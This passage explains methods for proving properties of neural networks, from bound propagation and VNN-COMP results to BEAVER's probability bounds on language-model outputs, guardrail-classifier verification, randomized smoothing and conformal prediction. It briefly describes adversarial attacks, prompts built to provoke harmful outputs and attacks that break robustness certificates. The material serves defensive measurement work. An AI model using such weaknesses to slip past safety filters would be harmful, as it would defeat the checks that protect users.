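Suppose the output *y* is safe if it is at least 1.75. The simplest method calculates an interval for each part. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The output is therefore at least 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which is too low a bound to prove that it is safe.

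But no input gives 1.6. The calculation combines the smallest possible sum, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.9, with the largest possible difference, which requires *x*₁ to be 1.1.

Carrying limits through a network from the inputs to the output is called bound propagation. Better versions carry formulas instead of plain numbers, so they keep track of how the parts depend on the same inputs. When *z* is between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line 0.5*z* + 0.1. Using this line for the second ReLU gives

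$$y\ge(x_1+x_2)-0.5(x_1-x_2)-0.1=0.5x_1+1.5x_2-0.1\ge 1.7$$

This is closer, but still below 1.75. The verifier can now split the problem according to the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂:

- If *x*₁ is at most *x*₂, the second ReLU gives zero, so *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 1.8.
- If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second ReLU gives *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *y* = 2*x*₂, which is also at least 1.8.

Every input belongs to at least one of these cases, so the output is always safe. No better limit is possible, because setting both inputs to 0.9 gives exactly 1.8.

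This method is called branch-and-bound. The verifier calculates bounds, splits the problem if they are too loose, and repeats this on any part that remains unsettled. The first ReLU needed no split because its input is always positive. In the worst case, a network with 300 ReLUs could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier is practical only if tight bounds settle most of them early.

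A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the specification. All three calculations above are sound, but interval bounds alone are not complete, because they fail to prove the 1.75 limit even though it holds. If the limit were 1.9, the input (0.9, 0.9) would be a counterexample and the network would be unsafe. A result of "not proved" may therefore mean only that the verifier's bounds were too loose or that it ran out of time, not that the network is unsafe.

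### What verifiers can settle

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. At least half of the participants had voted to include each regular benchmark.

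A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it reached no answer. Guessing would therefore raise its expected score only if the guess had more than about a 94% chance of being right. The organisers then scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois, with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. It combines formula-based bound propagation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second with 1,430.2.

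On the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. This percentage somewhat overstates the verifier's ability, because 1,080 of the problems involve very small networks that classify sentences. All 124 unsettled problems involve image classifiers. The table shows its results on some regular and extended benchmarks.

| Task of the networks | Parameters in each network | Problems settled |
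|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences already converted into numbers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 63 of 69 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Classifying photographs (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

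The collision-avoidance networks show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of less than two minutes for each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its specifications allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, and their designers had already removed layers to make them easier to verify, yet more than a third of their verification problems remained unsettled. Language models are also transformers, with billions of parameters. The two vision transformers also classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and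 proving that a label cannot change does not show that the label is correct.

For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, the benchmark designers had removed pictures that a basic method could already verify, so these shares are not general success rates either. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of another benchmark, Relusplitter, which includes networks that its designers rewrote to be harder to verify without changing their outputs. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how a developer builds a network as well as on what the network does.

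The competition has since grown. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems across 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. AI may therefore reduce the work needed to build verifiers as well as to write proofs.

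Computing time is still a constraint. One of the new benchmarks uses image classifiers trained to resist small changes in their inputs. Before the competition, the benchmark's designer gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six such networks. It ran out of time on 5% of the problems overall and on 14% for the worst network.

### When the verifier is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A tool's report that no counterexample exists is harder to check, so a bug in the tool could produce a false proof that nobody notices.

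To detect such bugs, the 2025 competition included a benchmark of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any "proof" had to be false. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, although it may have had an advantage because its team had proposed the benchmark.

Computers round numbers, and Kaulen and colleagues found that this could make the same counterexample violate a specification on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one in a million. Under exact scoring, the tool NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score on the benchmark fell to zero. On larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may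 explain some of these errors.

In 2026 the organisers stopped penalising a tool when another tool's counterexample depended on a tolerance. But as Ladner and colleagues point out, many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the network in use runs on a machine that rounds. A proof can therefore fail for outputs extremely close to the limit. A developer could reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter limit than necessary, such as 1.76 instead of 1.75 in the example.

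Kaulen and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics.

### Bounding what a language model might write

The verifiers in the competition mostly handle networks that give one definite output for each input. A language model instead assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a property.

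BEAVER needs an oracle, a program that checks whether a complete response satisfies the property. BEAVER records its progress in a token trie, a tree that starts from an empty response and adds one token (a word or part of a word) at each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model starts its response with those tokens. The tips of the tree form the frontier. Some tips are complete responses that satisfy the property, some are complete responses that violate it, and the rest are unresolved.

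The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the empty response. The lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1.
2. Choose the unresolved tip with the highest probability.
3. If the tip is an incomplete response, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add a branch for each. If it is complete, ask the oracle about it.
4. Update the bounds and return to step 2. Stop when every unresolved tip has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when the computing budget runs out.

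The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that satisfy the property. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that violate it. The gap between them is the probability that remains unresolved.

Suppose somebody asks a model for a private email address, and the property to prove is that the response does not contain the address. The model starts with "No" 60% of the time, with the address 30% of the time and with something else 10% of the time. It stops after "No" 90% of the time and after the address 80% of the time.

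| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Run the model after "No" | 0 | 1 |
| Ask the oracle about the complete response "No" (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54) | 0.54 | 1 |
| Run the model after the address | 0.54 | 1 |
| Ask the oracle about the complete response with the address (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) | 0.54 | 0.76 |

After three runs of the model, BEAVER has proved that the model keeps the address private with a probability between 54% and 76%. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the property holds with a probability below 90%, so this prompt is certainly risky.

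The BEAVER paper proves that always choosing the most probable tip reaches any given tolerance with the fewest runs of the model. It also compares BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Sampling is wasteful because it needs one run for every token, and a repeated response adds no information. In the example, more than half of the samples would be "No".

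Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. For each task they used 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky or safe, and how many it left undecided.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
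|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

With the same budget, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did for toxic text, and 1.2 times as many for insecure code. For email addresses, the two methods classified the prompts similarly, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs. BEAVER took about two minutes to check one prompt for toxic text or insecure code.

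Many of these results prove that a model is dangerous rather than safe. A prompt counted as "safe" can still produce a violation up to 10% of the time, which would be far too often for some uses. A stricter threshold would usually take more computation to prove. Nearly half of the results for code were undecided, so BEAVER did not show whether the model was safe on those prompts.

The individual bounds can support a statistical claim about a larger set of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a much larger collection, and they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the email prompts in that collection are risky for each model. This conclusion does not extend to other kinds of prompts.

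In BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues also studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of the requested code, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. A developer who checked only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

The guarantee depends heavily on the oracle. For toxic text, the oracle was another neural network, which counted a response as toxic if it gave any prefix of the response a score of at least 0.5. If that network misses an insult, BEAVER will count the insult as acceptable. This oracle ranks near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications because nobody can fully inspect the rule it applies.

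The responses were also very short, at no more than 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. If the most likely next token never has a probability above 90%, then after about 65 tokens every possible response has a probability below 0.001, the tolerance in the toxicity and code tests. BEAVER would stop before it finished checking any longer response. An ordinary chatbot answer can run to hundreds of tokens, so a faster computer alone won't be enough to extend the method to such answers.

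BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities for the next token. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can obtain them for a model with published weights. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot cannot use the method.

### Proving part of a guardrail

Developers often put a guardrail classifier in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that such classifiers catch every prompt in a harmful region. This is harder for text than for images, because text has no obvious equivalent of changing every pixel by a small amount. Bounds also become looser as they pass through the many layers of a transformer.

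They avoided both problems by verifying only the last step. A transformer first converts the prompt into a long list of numbers. The classification head then multiplies these by fixed weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. If number *i* lies between *l_i* and *u_i*, the lowest total in the box is

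$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_i\min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)$$

For example, suppose a head has weights 2 and −1 and no constant. If the first number lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 3, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, which becomes a score of about 0.27. A classifier that blocks prompts scoring above 0.5 would let the point (1, 3) through, although the centre of the box scores 0.82. The formula gives the exact minimum, so branch-and-bound is unnecessary.

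Kezins and colleagues tested classifiers they built from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box contained a counterexample, even when they drew several small boxes instead of one large one. So none of the classifiers is guaranteed to catch everything in its harmful region.

This does not prove that an attacker could get past them. A counterexample is a list of numbers that Kezins and colleagues cannot turn back into text, and there may be no prompt that produces it. The boxes were also a rough approximation of harm. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing. For GPT-2, the box also contained many harmless texts, so letting some of its contents through might be correct.

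A second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions and calculates how likely a point drawn from them is to be blocked. Coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced missed harm against false alarms. BERT reached 100% with a more cautious threshold. These figures assume that harmful prompts follow the fitted distributions, and that assumption is least likely to hold for prompts from someone searching for one that gets through.

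Neither method verifies the transformer that converts text into numbers, though it contains almost all of the classifier's parameters. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP have the same gap. Their designers altered each sentence in various ways, converted each version into 30 numbers and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof covers everything in the box, but another rewording of the sentence might fall outside it.

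### From a network to a system

Even a complete proof about a network may cover only one decision. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. These closed-loop systems have a separate competition, described by Sasaki et al., because VNN-COMP concentrates on the network's outputs alone.

VNN-COMP has some exceptions. In one benchmark, the network includes a model of the surroundings, and the task is to prove or refute that a system that starts in a safe state will always stay in one, as in the proof for the water tank. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for six of the 12 problems and refuted it for the other six. The networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and described systems with two to six variables.

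These results support the guarantee view for small networks with precise specifications. The verifier α,β-CROWN is free to download, though some problems also require commercial software. A company that uses a small network to control machinery can often find out whether a dangerous output is possible. If it never checks and the network later produces a dangerous output that a verifier would have found, the company could hardly call the failure unavoidable.

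For large language models, none of these tools can prove that every full-length response to every prompt is safe. Developers can prove narrower statements, such as a limit on how often a model reveals an address in a short reply to a particular prompt. They can also verify the conventional software around the model, including the code that controls which actions the model may take.

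## Certified robustness to changed inputs

The verifiers in VNN-COMP left many problems unsettled for image classifiers far smaller than those in commercial use. Two other methods, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks, work on much larger models, but they can prove only that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly.

Robustness matters because small changes to an input can flip a classifier's output. An attacker can usually alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier labels it differently. Text classifiers have the same weakness. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a spam email that gets past a filter once the sender deletes an unimportant word such as "just".

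Developers have tried many defences, including adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data. Passing a test shows only that a defence stopped the particular attack used. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many such defences. A certificate covers every change to the input up to a stated size, called the certified radius, including changes made by attacks not yet invented.

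For images, researchers often measure the size of a change by its L2 distance. They scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, square the change in each value, add up the squares and take the square root. A model's certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that it labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius.

### Taking a vote under noise

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a more stable one in three steps:

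1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
2. Ask the classifier to label each copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

A small change to the original image barely alters the whole collection of noisy copies, so it cannot shift the vote by much. Let *p*_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote has the same winner for every change smaller than

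$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius is

0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. With two labels, that classifier divides the inputs along a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. In the example, a change of size 0.5 could lower the winner's share from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%. The votes alone therefore cannot justify a radius larger than 0.64. The theorem holds however the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

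The main drawback is that the method needs many samples. Nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower limit from a finite number of votes. If 90 of 100 copies get the winning label, the limit is about 0.78 and the radius falls to 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get it, the radius is 0.63. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds for each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius they could certify from 100,000 votes was about 1.9, which would require every vote to agree.

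The votes might also be unrepresentative by chance. Cohen and colleagues limited the probability of a false certificate to 0.1% per image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even this is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it requires many more samples. But even without more samples, lowering it often shrinks the certified radius only slightly. In the example with 90,000 votes, reducing the probability to one in a million would shrink the radius from 0.632 to 0.628.

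An attacker who cannot change the winning label may still bring the vote close enough to a tie that the system abstains. The certificate therefore protects against a changed label more than against disruption.

Noise makes images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3, their best classifier certified 12% and labelled 44% of unaltered images correctly.

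### Limiting how fast the output can change

A second approach builds the limit into the network. A function has a Lipschitz constant *K* if its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by a margin of 0.6, and this margin has a Lipschitz constant of 2. A change smaller than 0.3 cannot close the gap, so the certified radius is

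$$R=\frac{\text{margin}}{K}=\frac{0.6}{2}=0.3$$

With more than two labels, the radius is the smallest of those calculated for each label other than the predicted one. The calculation needs only one run of the network and has no sampling error.

A useful value of *K* is hard to find. A network's constant is at most the product of the constants of its layers, but this product can be much too large. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.1, the product is about 21, and the certified radius is 21 times smaller than it would be with constants of 1. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it, so their constant is exactly 1. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters.

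LipNeXt requires less computation. Its training method adjusts each matrix in small steps that keep it very nearly orthogonal, then corrects the accumulated errors after each pass through the data. The network combines information from different parts of a picture by moving some of its numbers to neighbouring positions. Like an orthogonal matrix, this does not enlarge differences between inputs. Hu and colleagues could therefore train ImageNet models with one and two billion parameters, though their CIFAR-10 models are smaller. The table compares LipNeXt's results with those of earlier Lipschitz networks. Some models were trained on extra pictures generated by another AI model.

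| Model | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Cayley (2021), 21 million parameters | 0.14 | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| BRONet (2025), 68 million | 0.14 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet, 68 million, extra pictures | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, extra pictures | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
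| **ImageNet** | | | |
| BRONet, 86 million | 0.14 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet, 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 20 percentage points in five years. Better architecture accounts for only part of this gain. A larger network with the 2021 type of layer reaches 77.7% when trained with extra images and newer methods. On ImageNet, BRONet with extra images reaches 40.7%, only half a point below LipNeXt without them. Much of the apparent limit of Lipschitz networks was therefore due to a shortage of data and computing power.

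LipNeXt's guarantee has no sampling error, but it covers fewer images than randomized smoothing does at a radius of 1 on ImageNet. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images at that radius, while randomized smoothing had already certified 37% in 2019.

### A ceiling on certified accuracy

Some of the remaining gap may be irreducible. Zhang and Sun argue that the Bayes error rises when a classifier has to give the same answer throughout a region around each input. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the right label is "positive" above zero and "negative" below it. A classifier can label all of these inputs correctly. But if the label must stay correct when an attacker moves the input by up to 0.1, no classifier can succeed on more than 90% of inputs. The attacker can move an input from just above zero to just below it, where unmoved inputs need the opposite label.

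This limit depends on the size of the change. It rises to 95% if the attacker can move inputs by only 0.05. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a weaker requirement, that classifiers resist most small changes instead of all of them, and finds that the limit then corresponds to that of a much smaller region of allowed changes.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. The best certified accuracy among the methods they considered rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% does not contradict this bound, because the two figures cover different sets of changes. But the bound depends on an estimate of how the classes overlap, and such estimates may be unreliable. Ushio and colleagues give an example in which an estimated error floor for CIFAR-10 was higher than an existing model's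 error rate.

Certified training can also reduce accuracy far more than a ceiling of this kind would explain. Zhang and Sun report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 can drop by up to 60% when the certificate must cover changes of 8/255 to every pixel value. Developers also have to choose which radius to favour. At a radius of 0.42, a 2022 network called AOL certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 43.3%. But AOL labels only 71.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

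### What the radius means for a photograph

An L2 radius of 1 allows one pixel value to change from black to white, or 1,000 values to change by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, and spreading the change evenly over them alters each by less than one level. LipNeXt's best ImageNet result is for about one-seventh of that radius.

Many harmless changes are much larger. Brightening every value in the same picture by 10 levels gives an L2 distance of about 15, although a person would still recognise everything in it. Rotating the picture slightly or photographing the object in fog can also change many pixel values by a large amount. A certificate at a radius of 1 therefore does not cover most of the ways a road sign's appearance might change.

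The certificates are more relevant when an attacker has to hide the attack, for example by making invisible changes to a picture before uploading it. Even then, they protect only the pictures that receive a certificate. A company that uses an image classifier on uploaded pictures could add randomized smoothing without access to the network's internals, but the classifier has to work well on noisy images.

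### Certificates for text

Words, unlike pixels, do not have brightness levels, so certificates for text usually count how many words an attacker may change. One method hides random words instead of adding noise. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, and the classifier votes on many copies that each show four random words and hide the rest. If an attacker changes one word, it is visible in only 20% of the copies, and the other 80% give the same result as before. At least one changed word is visible in 37% of copies if the attacker changes two, and in 51% if the attacker changes three. When 90% of the original votes are "positive", changing two words leaves at least 53% positive, but changing three could reverse the result, so the certified radius is two words.

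Hiding fewer words would preserve more of the meaning but weaken the certificate. If each copy showed ten words, one changed word would appear in half of the copies, and a 90% vote would not be enough to certify robustness to even that one change.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace the hidden words with synonyms and discard copies whose meaning has drifted. Using GPT-3.5, they certified robustness to an average of 1.58 changed words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. These figures apply to a shortened text, because the method first asks a language model to cut the input down to its most important words. An attacker who edits the original might change which words survive the cut. The formula also includes a factor for how stable the meaning is when words are replaced with synonyms, so the result is only as reliable as the value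 chosen for that factor.

Real attacks can also change the input by much more than the certified radius. When CluCERT protected the open language model Vicuna, the attack program TextBugger still succeeded in 41.3% of its attempts on film reviews.

Other text certificates may be wrong even within their radius. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) attacked certificates for mixture-of-experts models, which send each part of the input to a few of many smaller networks. On film reviews, the attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates issued by existing methods. *CertMoE* attributes these failures to the routing, because a changed word can cause different networks to run. That explanation is doubtful because a model with routing is still a single function from inputs to outputs, and the basic voting argument works for any function. The failures may instead come from approximations in the text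 methods, or the attacks may have targeted the underlying model rather than the vote. A buyer should ask for the results of attacks on the certificates as well as the certificates themselves.

Measuring changes by the number of words altered also creates a problem that more computing power cannot solve. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review alters one word and reverses the right answer, so a classifier that kept its answer after every one-word change would get one of the two reviews wrong. A useful certificate would have to cover only changes that preserve the meaning, and nobody has precisely specified those.

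### Models that read images and text

An attacker may alter a picture to make a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, comply with a harmful request. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the model many noisy copies of the picture and use a second model to judge whether each reply is harmful. If most replies are harmless, they can calculate a radius within which no change to the picture would alter that majority verdict. They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open model.

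On four graphics processors, the method took 2.8 seconds with 100 noisy pictures and about 38 seconds with 1,000. With 100 pictures, the certified radius was roughly half of what Seferis and colleagues obtained with 10,000. For at least one request, the method could certify nothing because the model mostly gave harmful replies to the noisy pictures.

The certificate does not cover changes to the text of the request, and it depends on how the second model labels replies. The proof allows for labelling mistakes, but assumes that the model mislabels harmful and harmless replies equally often. Suppose it instead labels 20% of harmful replies as harmless and never mislabels a harmless one. If it labels 90% of replies as harmless, only 87.5% are, and the calculated radius is too large.

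Attackers can often change the text and the picture together. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that separate certificates for each do not guarantee robustness when both change, because an attack may stay within both limits and still succeed. They developed a joint certificate and applied it to LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter, using memes that are hateful only when the words and picture are combined.

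Among 100 examples where at least one method could certify something, the joint certificate covered an average of about three tokens added to the end of the text. When an attacker could change any tokens, the average fell to 0.33. The method certified almost nothing with five or more added tokens, so it does not protect against an attacker who can add a whole sentence. Each input took about 500 seconds to certify.

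Delattre and colleagues also used a very cautious filter, which flags an input if a noisy copy of it has more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of looking unsafe. This low threshold makes it much easier to certify that the filter will still flag a hateful meme after the meme is altered, but the filter would presumably flag many harmless memes too.

### Whether the price is worth paying

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) argue that running a model about 2,000 times on every input is often wasteful, because most inputs do not come from attackers. They propose a faster check that approves an answer if the model is confident enough about one noisy copy of the input. To set the confidence threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred sample inputs and measure how often the faster check approves answers that the full certificate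 cannot certify.

The low-compute check gives a weaker, marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs rather than for each one. In the main experiments, attacks should both change the answer and pass the check on at most 5% of inputs. The table gives results for ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. The models differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Runs of the model per picture | Guarantee |
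|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 56.1% | 2,000 | For each picture, with a small chance of error |
| Cheap check | 48.5% | 51 | On average |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.2% | 1 | For each picture |

Most of the 51 runs are used to choose the label by majority vote. The saving is largest for very small changes. At a radius of 0.5, only 29% of pictures pass the faster check, compared with 55% for the full certificate. For news articles, the faster check's certified accuracy falls from 66.3% with one inserted token to 4.5% with five. The full certificate's accuracy also falls, from 84.7% to 14.5%. Much of this decline therefore comes from the difficulty of certifying text by either method.

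Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the faster check for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. It is harder to use for security, because the 5% limit assumes that the original inputs are typical and not chosen by the attacker. An attacker who can submit any picture might look for a type that the check often gets wrong and keep submitting pictures of that type. The limit may also fail for a rare class of pictures even when it holds overall. Running the full certificate whenever the faster check rejects an answer restores most of the lost coverage, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the faster check accepted.

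## Bounds from samples: conformal prediction and failure-free testing

A company can also bound a system's errors by checking it on a sample of cases, without certifying any single input. Conformal prediction uses the sample to calculate how many answers the system must offer for the right one to be among them at least, say, 90% of the time. Failure-free testing calculates how high the failure rate could still be after a long run without failures. Neither method requires access to the model's internals, so both work on language models far too large for a verifier, but they assume that later cases will resemble the sample.

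### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options and gives each option a probability. The developer will accept a 10% chance that the right answer is missing from the output. Split conformal prediction, the standard version of the method, has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer looks wrong to the model. One simple choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that answer.
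2. Take 999 questions that the model did not see in training, and calculate the score of the right answer to each. These are the calibration cases.
3. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest and use the 900th as the threshold.
4. For a new question, output every option that scores at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the system outputs every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives one option 95%, the system outputs only that option. If the probabilities are 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%, it outputs the first three.

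With *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example this is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 999 calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. This holds if, for instance, all 1,000 are random draws from the same pool. Ignoring ties, the score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. It has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 900, and whenever it does, the output includes the right answer.

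This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. A bad model produces long lists instead of extra errors. A model that scored the options at random would still include the right answer 90% of the time, but it would list an average of 3.6 of the four options.

Conformal prediction can have an error rate below the Bayes error because that limit applies only to a system that must give a single answer. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the Bayes error was 10%. A system that replied "yes or no" in half of the unsettled cases, which is a quarter of all cases, would be right 95% of the time, but those replies would give the user no information.

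The strictest error rate that *n* calibration cases can support is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.1% for 999 cases. For any stricter rate, the system has to output every option. The 90% figure is also an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. For a particular sample of 999, the true figure usually lies between 88% and 92%, so a cautious developer would aim a little above 90%.

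### Deleting doubtful claims

Nobody could list every answer a chatbot might give, such as every possible biography of a person. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses this by making answers less specific. A less specific answer covers more possibilities, just as a longer list does. For example, if a model gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as "Kentucky", it is right as long as he was born anywhere in the state.

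Their system breaks each response into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For each calibration response, people check every claim, and the developer records the highest score given to a false one. The developer then sets the threshold from these numbers in the usual way. In a new response, the system deletes every claim whose score is at or below the threshold. With a target of 80%, this has at least an 80% chance of removing all the false claims.

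To estimate confidence, Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer the same prompt five more times and counted how often each claim reappeared. They tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. Of GPT-4's original biographies, 25–30% were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. It cut one biography of a Romanian activist to his name, dates, region and occupation, removing the claims about his political party and his historical research. For questions that people had typed into Google, the method raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims.

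An empty response counts as correct, so, as with abstention, the guarantee means little without a figure for how much text survives.

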